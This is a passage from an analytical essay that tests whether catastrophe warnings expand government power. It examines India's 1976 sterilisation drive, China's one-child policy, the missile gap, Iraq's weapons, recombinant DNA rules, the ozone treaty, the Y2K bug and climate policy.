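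India's ministers had heard the warning for years and still rejected compulsion. Their successors accepted it after June 1975, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. A court had just found her guilty of electoral malpractice, and neither the verdict nor the emergency had anything to do with population.

In April 1976 India's government announced that states could pass compulsory sterilisation laws if they thought it necessary. The national target for 1976–77 was 4.3 million operations, according to The Luminary, a Lancaster University postgraduate magazine. Officials recorded about 8.3 million, mostly vasectomies, which was more than three times the previous year's total. According to Matthew Connelly's history *Fatal Misconception*, quoted by Econlib (2008), people who refused could lose irrigation water, electricity,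 ration cards, rickshaw licences, medical care or pay rises. Teachers and policemen had quotas to fill and could lose their pay or jobs if they missed them. A commission of inquiry later received reports of 1,690 deaths and of 110,701 sterilisations of people who were ineligible because they were unmarried, were over 55 or had fewer than two children.

Haryana, next to Delhi, reached more than four times its target, while Kerala, in the far south, fell slightly short. The warning cannot explain this difference, because the whole country had heard it. *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?* (Sur, 2021) cites an earlier finding that a state capital's distance from Delhi accounted for two-thirds of the variation between states. Distance had made no difference the year before. The likely reason for the change is Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's younger son, who held no government post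 but bullied the chief ministers within his reach. His influence helps explain where the drive was worst, but there probably would have been no national drive without decades of talk about a population explosion.

Williams (2014) argues in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* that officials had a different motive. In her account, they saw sterilisation as a technical fix for poverty, which Indira Gandhi had promised to abolish, and economists had long treated population control as a condition of development. On that view, officials were driven more by a desire for growth than by fear of famine. Either way, population experts gave the programme an aim, some money and considerable respectability, and the state of emergency gave officials the authority to carry it out.

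### The voters' answer

In January 1977 Gandhi called an election she expected to win. Newspapers were again free to report the abuses, and more than half of the election coverage mentioned them. Her Congress party lost 141 of the 142 seats in the states with the largest increases in sterilisation, where it had won 80% at the previous election. Sterilisation was probably not the only reason, because the same states had suffered more of the Emergency's other abuses. In Pelras and Renk's figures, the most coercive third of states had 5.6 complaints of arrest, detention or abuse of power per 100,000 people, compared with 2.1 in the least coercive third.

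The number of sterilisations fell below a million the following year, and national compulsion never came back, even after Gandhi returned to office in 1980. Milder parts of the programme lasted much longer. The central government set contraceptive targets for the states until 1996, and in *India* (2012) Human Rights Watch said that numerical targets, especially for sterilising women, were still creating a coercive environment. In 1976 Parliament also amended the constitution to freeze each state's share of seats, so that states that reduced their birth rates would not lose influence, and it later extended the freeze to 2026.

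The drive also weakened the government's ability to persuade people. Health workers who had pressed people into sterilisation camps later asked the same people to bring in their babies for vaccination. Pelras and Renk compared children born after April 1976 with their older siblings and with older children in the same villages. They estimate that in a state where half of the sterilisations exceeded the target, the younger children were 17% less likely to have received any vaccine and 34% less likely to have received the one against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. The second estimate is less certain because it is not statistically significant in the comparison between siblings.

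### China and the missile scientist

China's one-child policy provides the best evidence that a catastrophe warning shaped a coercive law. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced the policy to Song Jian, a Soviet-trained specialist in missile guidance. Greenhalgh (2003) found that its core ideas came from Western science, particularly the Club of Rome's work, rather than communist doctrine. According to Law & Liberty, Song picked up *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* in Helsinki, reproduced their tables and images in China without attribution, and seems not to have realised that many Western scientists disputed them.

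Song treated population the way engineers treat a missile, as something to steer towards a target. His group claimed that China's ideal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less. The country already had nearly a billion people, many of them young. Two children per couple would keep each generation about the same size, while one would halve it. Given the doubtful target of 700 million, the computer model was bound to produce a figure close to one child per couple, because nothing higher would reach the target in time.

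Greenhalgh argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that the prestige and resources of defence science allowed Song to persuade China's leaders that his solution was the only one. Song was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser (UC Irvine, *Of Population Projections and Projectiles*, 2010). Few people in China could check the figures, because Mao's government had dismantled demography but kept its weapons scientists at work.

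But the state was limiting births by force long before Song's projections. Whyte, Wang and Cai point out in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) that in 1971 the State Council ordered a cut in annual population growth from 2.5% to 1% in the cities and 1.5% in the countryside by 1975. Local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles, and some factories had quotas for babies. The average number of children per woman fell from nearly six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. At least 70% of the decline up to 2015 happened before the one-child policy began.

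China's leaders also had an economic reason to go further. Deng Xiaoping wanted income per head to reach $1,000 by 2000, and *China's Population Policy in Historical Context* (White, 2016) reports that the scientists tied this goal to a limit of 1.2 billion people. The leadership feared the population would reach 1.5 billion. With the same output, income per head would be 25% higher at 1.2 billion, so a government that judged itself by that measure had a motive to restrict births whether or not it expected a catastrophe. Whyte, Wang and Cai see Song's work as a scientific-sounding justification for a one-child rule that leaders were already considering in 1978.

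White and Greenhalgh give the scientists more credit for persuading Deng. But all of them agree that coercive limits came first and that Song's projections helped make them stricter. Without Song, China would probably still have had a harsh policy, perhaps a limit of two children with a long gap between them.

The stricter rule caused great suffering for little demographic gain. In 1983 doctors carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, many of them forced. That year, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the United Nations gave its population award jointly to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, who ran China's programme. Fertility did not begin a sustained fall until the late 1980s. Officials later claimed that the policy had prevented 400 million births. That figure grew out of an estimate of 338 million since 1970, which assumed that birth rates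 would otherwise have hardly fallen. In 16 countries with birth rates similar to China's in 1970 but no compulsory limits, the average rate fell from 35.6 per thousand to 22 by 1998.

The government also kept this power for decades. It relaxed the one-child rule for many rural families in 1984 but kept it for most city couples until 2016, when it allowed everyone two children. It raised the limit to three in 2021, though by then the country needed more births, and its population began to shrink the next year. The birth-planning bureaucracy had its own staff and targets, and it could ruin a local official's career over a missed quota. The ratchet theory predicts that such a bureaucracy will survive.

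The warning about overpopulation alarmed presidents, planners and foundation officers, who then acted to limit how many children other people had. Public fear played little part in the coercion that followed in India and China. Villagers and farmers did not demand these measures, and many hid from the people enforcing them. Mencken's account fits these cases badly, because he described politicians who frighten the people they mean to govern.

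### The missile gap

American voters were frightened after October 1957, when the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit. A rocket powerful enough to do that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Over the next few years, critics of the Eisenhower administration warned of a coming missile gap, when the Soviet Union would have so many more intercontinental missiles than the United States that it could attack and survive. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 such missiles and the United States 70.

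Official estimates were lower than Alsop's, and they fell as the evidence improved.

| Date of US estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | As many as 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 in place |

The true number in 1961 appears to have been four. The United States had several dozen, so the gap was in America's favour.

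The early estimates were defensible as a worst case. They described how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but newspapers reported them as forecasts. American U-2 spy planes had found no deployed missiles, but they had photographed only part of the country. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the exaggeration by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He gained from it as much as any American contractor did, because it made his country look stronger than it was.

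Estimates also differed according to each service's interest in the budget. In June 1961 the US Air Force, which ran the land-based missiles and wanted many more, thought the Soviet Union had at least 120 launchers. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for funds, correctly thought there were only a few. Before the 1960 election, Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, and Senator John F. Kennedy both used the alleged gap against the Republicans. Eisenhower doubted that it existed but would not reveal the secret photographs behind his doubts. In his farewell address he warned against the influence of the "military-industrial complex". The president was resisting an alarm spread by candidates to succeed him, which does not fit easily with any theory that treats "the government" as a single interest.

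Within weeks of Kennedy's inauguration, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no missile gap. The administration expanded the missile programme anyway. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on 41 Polaris submarines. Eisenhower had started both programmes, so the country would have had a large force in any case, and the Air Force had asked for far more than 1,000 Minutemen. But McNamara, who had ordered the missiles, said publicly in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. His statement is unusually direct evidence that poor information made the force larger.

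The growing arsenal did not make the government larger relative to the economy. Defence spending fell from about 10% of GDP in 1958 to about 7% in 1965, because the economy was growing quickly and missiles are cheap compared with soldiers. The alarm also did little to expand the government's authority over its own citizens.

### Is there a nuclear ratchet?

Coyne and Hall argue in *The Nuclear Ratchet* (2025), an article published by the Independent Institute, that the American nuclear arsenal grew out of two overlapping crises. Fear of Nazi Germany justified the first bombs, and fear of the Soviet Union justified the thousands that followed. They extend Higgs's model to cases in which a second crisis begins before government has scaled back after the first.

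This works well for the rise in the American stockpile, from nothing in early 1945 to 31,255 warheads in 1967. It works less well for the decline since then, as the stockpile has fallen by 88% to around 3,700. The world total has fallen by about 80% from its Cold War peak, according to RealClearWire's *Is Man or Machine the Greater Nuclear Danger* (2025). The American stockpile still meets Higgs's definition of a ratchet because it remains above its starting point, but that starting point was zero, so even one remaining warhead would meet the definition.

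Coyne and Hall try to explain the reductions, crediting ideology with restraining the use of the weapons. That explanation is hard to test without a separate measure of ideology. Some of the early reduction also came from the military replacing crude weapons with fewer, more accurate ones.

Fear also led governments to limit their own power. In *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, Miller and Arbatov describe how near misses and crises in the early Cold War led governments to build a system of agreements to restrain the arms race. People who warned of nuclear war wanted governments to have fewer weapons, and for several decades they partly succeeded. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, so this period of restraint may be over.

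The ratchet is easier to see in the government's powers. Since the 1940s, American presidents have been able to order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and the law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Neither power has shrunk.

### Iraq's weapons

Threat inflation is political scientists' term for presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, despite decades of crises and frightening forecasts. That alone does not prove the forecasts were inflated. It is more useful to compare what officials told the public with what their own analysts were telling them, and for Iraq both are on record.

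In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. In a classified estimate for Congress that October, the intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and might have a bomb within a year if it obtained fissile material from abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought the aluminium tubes cited as evidence were probably for ordinary rockets. The public version left out most of these doubts, and only a handful of legislators reportedly read beyond the summary of the classified one.

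UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the war. They found no active weapons programme, but they did find missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began to destroy them. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear work, and said that documents about uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The American-led team that searched afterwards concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Soldiers did find several thousand chemical shells, nearly all made before 1991.

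The main charge was false, but the agencies mostly believed it. In 1991 inspectors had discovered that Iraq was much closer to a bomb than Western intelligence had thought, and analysts did not want to make the same mistake again. Saddam had hidden weapons before and preferred to keep Iran unsure whether he still had them. Some informants also had their own reasons to exaggerate. The Iraqi engineer known as Curveball, whose story of mobile germ laboratories went into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, later admitted that he had lied to bring down the regime. Officials inflated the threat by claiming there was "no doubt" and by refusing to lower their confidence when the inspectors kept finding nothing.

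Congress authorised the use of force against Iraq in October 2002, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. By 2014 the war had cost the United States about $815 billion. Nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died violently. The Trump administration cited the authorisation in 2020 to justify killing an Iranian general, and Congress did not repeal it until December 2025, 14 years after the troops of the original war had gone home.

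### What the attacks of 2001 did

The government's stated reasons for war combined Iraq's weapons with the attacks of September 2001. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* (Krepon, 2021) lists fighting evil, keeping the worst weapons from the worst actors, and spreading democracy. There are two ways to separate the warning's effect from that of the attacks.

One way to separate the effect of the September 11 attacks from that of the warnings about Iraq's weapons is to compare polls over time. Gallup asked Americans several times whether they favoured sending troops to remove Saddam Hussein. In February 2001, 52% did. Support rose to 74% in November 2001, two months after the attacks, but was back to 53% by August 2002. The Bush administration then spent months warning about weapons, and support stood at 64% in the days before the invasion. On these figures, the attacks raised support by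 about 22 points and the weapons campaign raised it by about 11, though some of the 11 may have been the usual rise in support as war approaches. In a *Washington Post* poll of August 2003, 69% also thought it likely that Saddam had been personally involved in the attacks, although there was no good evidence that he had.

The American warning about Iraq in 1998 was much the same as in 2003, but the response was far smaller. President Bill Clinton warned that Saddam Hussein had dangerous weapons and would use them, and Congress made his removal official American policy that year. Clinton ordered four days of air strikes, whereas the 2003 warning was followed by an invasion.

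The weapons claims, then, seem unlikely to have led to an invasion without the attacks of September 2001, which also led directly to the new surveillance powers at home. But the attacks alone might not have been enough. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons as the one reason everyone could agree on. Britain's legal case for joining the invasion depended on UN resolutions about Iraq's weapons.

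### Closed circles and willing governments

The episodes have more in common than a warning that failed.

| Episode | Who held the evidence | Who might have objected | What leaders already wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1976 | Planners and their advisers | Opposition politicians, many of them in jail | Less poverty, quickly |
| China, 1979–80 | A few scientists with computers | Demographers with little standing | Higher income per head |
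| Missile gap | Intelligence agencies and the armed services | Eisenhower, who kept his best evidence secret | Missiles already in development |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Intelligence agencies | Congress and the UN inspectors | Saddam's removal |

Secrecy helped the alarm last because outsiders could not correct it. The missile gap disappeared from official estimates within months of the first good satellite photographs. But accurate information was not enough to stop a policy. Kennedy kept building missiles after he learned there was no gap, and the inspectors in Iraq reported their findings to governments that had already made up their minds. Someone also needed the power to stop the policy, as Indian voters had in 1977.

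How much blame a warning deserves depends partly on what the government already planned to do. China was already enforcing birth limits, the Pentagon was already developing missiles, and American policy already called for a new regime in Baghdad. The warnings seem to have made these policies harsher, larger or easier to defend, which is a real effect but a smaller one than people usually claim.

Checks on government power seem to have mattered more than the level of alarm. India's cabinet rejected compulsory sterilisation in 1967, soon after two failed monsoons, when fear of famine was at its height. Nine years later, when harvests were better but the opposition was in prison, officials sterilised eight million people in a year.

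## Warnings followed by limited rules or reversals: recombinant DNA, the ozone layer, the Year 2000 bug and climate change

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked for restrictions on their own recombinant DNA experiments, whereas the experts who warned of overpopulation had wanted to restrict other people. Most of the rules that followed the biologists' request were gone within ten years. This case and several others are hard to reconcile with a theory that warnings permanently enlarge government.

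### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, describes how the worry about it began. In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned to warn him that the virus might end up in a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed the experiment.

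By 1974 researchers could copy animal genes inside bacteria. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, this advance led Berg and ten colleagues to publish a letter that July asking scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiments. *Trust in Science* describes the first kind as those that could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the second as those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself.

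In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some work researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The NIH, which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976. They applied only to scientists with federal money, so private companies could legally ignore them.

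The biologists expected Asilomar to reassure the public. But Time's *Doomsday* reported that newspapers that had paid little attention to the subject printed scare headlines, and that Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. One critic compared the biologists to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reported that on the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT.

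Conditions were nearly ideal for an opportunist in Higgs's sense. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day. A milder House bill, which Zimmerman explained to legislators in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, would have extended the NIH's safety rules to private laboratories for two years. Congress passed neither bill, and New York's governor vetoed a state bill in 1977 after biologists lobbied against it. Cambridge asked eight citizens to study the question, then let the work resume under rules that Time called only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

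Harvard wanted a federal law if it would override stricter local ones. In June 1978 The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that the university had withdrawn its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened the override, and that a committee chairman had then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a replacement. This resembles the pattern Stigler described, in which regulated groups shape rules to their own benefit, but no law resulted.

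In his memoir, Fredrickson complains that the rules agreed at Asilomar made it harder to find out how large the risk was, because scientists could not run many of the experiments needed to measure it. The NIH eventually ran one of these experiments in a high-security laboratory. Its researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

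The NIH began loosening its 1976 guidelines in 1979 and moved much faster in the early 1980s. It exempted some kinds of experiment and left more of the reviewing to local institutions, as *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* explains. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee for recombinant DNA research, blames the slow start partly on an oversight in the guidelines, which had no clear procedure for changing them. Walters, who wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, estimates that the whole affair set research back two or three years at most.

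The feared epidemics never came, but nobody had the evidence to rule them out in 1974, so the warning was reasonable. It also clearly caused the rules, since nobody else was proposing any. A small part of the apparatus survived. Even some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to abolish the advisory committee in 1980 and 1981, but the NIH kept it, and it reviewed gene therapy trials until the late 2010s. Cambridge still requires permits for recombinant DNA research, and has become one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The committee took on new work as its first danger faded, which is a small example of what Higgs describes, although gene therapy really was risky and killed a trial volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, in 1999.

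### The ozone layer

A month before Berg's letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from cancer-causing ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any such loss of ozone.

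The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and then the alarm faded. The National Academy of Sciences' estimate of the eventual loss of ozone fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. A sceptic could reasonably have called the ozone warning another exaggerated scare. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, a larger and more sudden loss than the theory had predicted.

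In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They were still acting partly on a forecast, because they did not yet have proof that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Proof came soon afterwards, and governments turned the cut into a phase-out. Every country has now joined the treaty. At a meeting in November 2026, the treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

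American regulators limited supply by giving each producer an allowance based on its past market share. As public-choice economists would expect, this also benefited the existing producers. If such limits let producers sell 500 million pounds of a chemical and raise its price by a dollar a pound, the producers earn an extra $500 million for making less of it, and no newcomer can undercut them.

Congress took some of that windfall with a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, which started at $1.37 a pound in 1990 for the most common CFCs. The tax raised hundreds of millions of dollars a year at first, but revenue collapsed as people stopped using the chemicals. The law still raises the rate by 45 cents every year, and by 2026 it had reached $19.30 a pound. Measured by the rate, this taxing power is 14 times as large as it was in 1990, though the tax now brings in almost no revenue.

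### DuPont changes sides

DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, spent more than a decade disputing the warning. In September 1986 it supported international limits, but in early March 1988 it still told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, days after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over populated areas, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

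People who see DuPont as a bootlegger, in Yandle's sense of a firm that profits from a moral cause, have a good case. CFCs were a mature product with thin margins and brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue. DuPont was ahead of most rivals in developing substitutes, but these cost several times as much, and few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. The company preferred a treaty to another American ban because a treaty would also bind its European competitors.

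But DuPont had nearly the same financial incentives in early March 1988 as at the end of the month, so profit alone does not explain the timing. The company had promised in the 1970s to stop production if the science showed a hazard, and the new report made that promise hard to evade. DuPont's interest in substitutes probably explains why it gave in so quickly, and why the tobacco companies, which had nothing else to sell to smokers, did not. The company's motives do not affect whether CFCs destroy ozone.

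### Did the treaty stay within its purpose?

Ozone recovers slowly because CFCs last for decades in the air. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

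The size of the ozone hole in a single year can mislead in either direction about the long-term trend. WMO (2026) reported in September that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades. Two months later, the US agency NOAA (2026) announced that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and attributed its size to unusual weather. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak levels.

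The treaty's powers have mostly stayed within their purpose and did not expand into general regulation of the chemical industry. Its fund for helping poorer countries is $695 million for 2027–2029, or about $230 million a year. In 2027 the administrators will try shortening one of their annual meetings from five days to four.

One clear expansion came in 2016, though, when governments extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains that HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer and that governments added them because they warm the climate. Someone arguing for a ratchet can fairly cite this extension and the support it received from chemical companies that held patents on the next generation of coolants. But each country had to ratify the amendment separately, so officials could not quietly extend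 their own powers.

The treaty's narrow scope has also made it less effective. It exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that these exempt uses are slowing the recovery. The delay could be as long as a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), which also mentions damage from space debris.

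### The Year 2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits. In 1999, such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 99, and get 64. In 2000, it would subtract 35 from 00 and get minus 35. Programmers had known this for decades, but by the late 1990s banks, power companies and hospitals depended on millions of lines of such code. Edward Yardeni, a well-known Wall Street economist, put the chance of a global recession at 70%, and some Americans stored food and water.

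The research firm Gartner estimated that repairing the Year 2000 bug would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. The US Commerce Department put the American total at about $100 billion. The federal government spent roughly $8.5 billion of that on its own systems, or about 0.1% of federal spending while the repairs were under way.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon could not process images from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

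People still disagree about whether the Year 2000 repairs prevented a disaster or no disaster was coming. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia started late, spent much less and had few problems. This is their best evidence, because these countries are the closest thing to a control group. But they relied less on old custom-built software, benefited from corrections American companies had already made to products sold everywhere, and could learn from early starters which systems needed attention. The comparison suggests that a good deal of the later spending was unnecessary, but it cannot show that the whole $300 billion was.

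The Year 2000 bug's effect on government power is much less disputed. Bank examiners checked on repairs, and regulators made listed companies disclose their progress, mostly under authority they already had. The two best-known federal laws mainly protected businesses. A 1998 law made it safer for companies to share information about their readiness by limiting the use of their statements against them in court. A 1999 law gave companies up to 90 days to respond to a complaint and fix the fault before a customer could sue, and capped punitive damages against small firms.

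Technology companies and business groups had lobbied for the 1999 law, and trial lawyers had fought it. Higgs would recognise the opportunism of an industry using alarm about its own defective products to reduce its liability for them. But the law limited what courts could make the industry do. It applied only to failures before 2003, and President Clinton's council on the Year 2000 problem closed in 2000. Consultants had made a great deal of money from the problem, but that work ended too.

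The Year 2000 bug had a fixed deadline, and on 2 January 2000 anyone could see that the power was still on. Most of the people who would suffer from a failure also owned the faulty computers, so a bank, for example, had reason to protect its own accounts without a law requiring it.

### Climate change

Climate change is a harder case for the claim that warnings expand government power. Scientists and politicians have warned of severe harm for nearly forty years, with support from governments, universities and much of the press. If warnings reliably produced taxes and controls, these should have produced a great many.

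The central forecasts of warming have held up fairly well. In 1990 the UN's climate panel predicted warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued unchecked, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C, and the rate since then has been a little over 0.2°C. Some of the more dramatic claims failed. In 2009 Al Gore, the former US vice president, publicised a forecast that the Arctic Ocean might have almost no summer ice within five to seven years, but the ocean still has ice every September.

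To limit climate change, economists usually recommend a carbon price, which makes emitters pay for each tonne of greenhouse gas. Direct carbon prices now cover just over 29% of world emissions, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). There are 87 such policies, with an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. Carbon pricing raised more than $107 billion in 2025, up from less than $30 billion in 2016.

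So government has grown, but from a tiny base. A carbon price of $21 a tonne adds about 19 cents to a gallon of petrol. Averaged over all emissions, including the 71% with no direct price, the price is about $6 a tonne, or roughly five cents a gallon. Revenue from carbon pricing is about 0.1% of world output.

Governments have also taken back some of what they introduced.

| Measure | Started | What happened next |
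|---|---|---|
| Australia's carbon price | 2012 | Parliament repealed it in 2014, but later tightened limits on large industrial sites |
| Canada's charge on fuels | 2019 | The government ended it from April 2025, while large industrial emitters still pay |
| US greenhouse gas limits on cars | Agreed in 2010 | The EPA abolished them in February 2026, and opponents went to court |
| US ethanol mandate | 2005 | Continues |
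| EU emissions trading | 2005 | Continues, with a shrinking cap |
| EU phase-out of new petrol cars by 2035 | Agreed in 2023 | The European Commission proposed weakening it in December 2025 |

Canada had returned most of the money from the charge through rebates, and most households got back more than they paid directly. The rebates made little difference, because drivers saw the charge at every petrol station and the rebate only four times a year. The end of the charge was the main reason global carbon tax revenue fell by 20% in 2025, to $27 billion, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

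In the same year, revenue from emissions trading rose by 13% to more than $80 billion. Under that system, factories and power stations buy permits and their customers pay through higher prices, with no separate carbon charge on their bills. This supports Higgs's argument that governments can keep hidden costs in place more easily than visible ones, although one country accounts for most of the fall in taxes.

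The United States has gone furthest in reversing its climate policy. The Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, and a national emissions trading bill failed there in 2010. In 2022 Congress chose subsidies instead, expecting to spend several hundred billion dollars on clean energy. In 2025 it ended many of them early, even though a large share of the new factories were in Republican districts. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on these gases from vehicles. The president's appointees made the agency argue that it had never had this power, although permanent agencies usually defend their powers. Some states, including California and Washington, still price carbon themselves.

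### The critics' best evidence

Carbon prices understate how much climate warnings have expanded government power, because governments often prefer mandates and subsidies. The European Union limits the carbon dioxide that carmakers' new cars may emit, requires member states to increase their use of renewable energy, and since January 2026 has made importers of steel, cement and some other goods account for the emissions from making them. These powers affect ordinary purchases, and few of them would exist without warnings about climate change.

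Germany's renewable energy law guaranteed the owners of wind turbines and solar panels a fixed price for their electricity, usually for 20 years. By the late 2010s these payments added more than €20 billion a year to electricity bills. In 2022 the government moved the cost from bills to its own budget, where households were less likely to notice it. The guarantees were effectively contracts, so a later government that did not believe the warnings about climate change would still have had to honour them.

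The American ethanol mandate may be the strongest example of a rule that has lasted even as the case for it weakened. Congress required fuel companies to blend ethanol into petrol in 2005 and greatly expanded the rule in 2007, citing both dependence on foreign oil and the climate. Since then domestic oil production has risen sharply, and many environmentalists have turned against corn ethanol, which some studies find no cleaner than petrol. The mandate survives because ethanol takes more than a third of the American corn crop and farm states matter in presidential elections. In 2025 the administration that rejected the EPA's climate finding proposed record blending requirements.

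Critics are therefore right that climate warnings have led to lasting government powers, and about who often defends them. But the theory also has to explain why the measures that lasted are so scattered, and why Canada ended a modest fuel charge despite such prominent warnings.

### Why some powers stayed narrow

Defining the hazard precisely helped keep the rules limited. The ozone treaty lists chemicals by name, and the NIH's guidelines covered particular kinds of experiment, so an official who wanted to control something else had to ask for a new decision. "Terrorism" and "overpopulation" have no such limits, and neither does "climate", since almost everything people do emits some carbon.

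CFCs were also easier to replace than fossil fuels. Countries could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators, but fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and a coal company cannot switch products as easily as DuPont did. Government analysts put the ozone treaty's benefits to Americans at more than a hundred times the cost, so the United States would have gained even by acting alone. When a country cuts its greenhouse gas emissions, most of the benefit goes to other countries. If it spends $1 billion to prevent $5 billion of damage worldwide, and would itself have suffered 2% of that damage, it gets back $100 million.

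Organised opponents limited what governments did in several of these cases. Biologists helped to stop Kennedy's commission, and oil and coal companies fought carbon taxes for decades. Opponents organise when a rule would cost them money, whether or not the danger is real. The biologists happened to be right that their research was safe, but the fossil fuel companies were wrong about the climate, and some of their own scientists had told them so. A country where strong lobbies can block regulation will therefore have fewer rules, both useful and useless.

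Finally, it mattered who could change the rules. The NIH could relax its guidelines without waiting for Congress. If Kennedy's bill had passed, a commission with its own licences, inspectors and budget would have had to agree that it was no longer needed. The ozone treaty can also change quickly, because a two-thirds vote can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its list without every country ratifying again. Flexible rules can also become stricter. In response to evidence, the NIH loosened its DNA guidelines while the ozone treaty's members tightened theirs, as they should have if the DNA danger was imaginary and the ozone danger was real.

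### Which warnings people remember

We would learn very little about whether catastrophe warnings expand government power by counting these cases against India's sterilisation drive and the invasion of Iraq. All of them are famous, and warnings become famous for reasons connected with whether they led to more government power.

Suppose governments receive 1,000 serious warnings over a century, and 100 of them lead to a large and lasting expansion of power. Historians write about half of those 100, because they changed people's lives, but only 2% of the other 900. A reader would then find 50 cases of lasting expansion and 18 without it, and would conclude that warnings enlarge government about 74% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

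The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Environmental historians like the ozone treaty because it worked, and books about ignored warnings begin with the disasters that followed. Hardly anyone writes about warnings that officials ignored and no disaster followed, though these are probably the most common kind.

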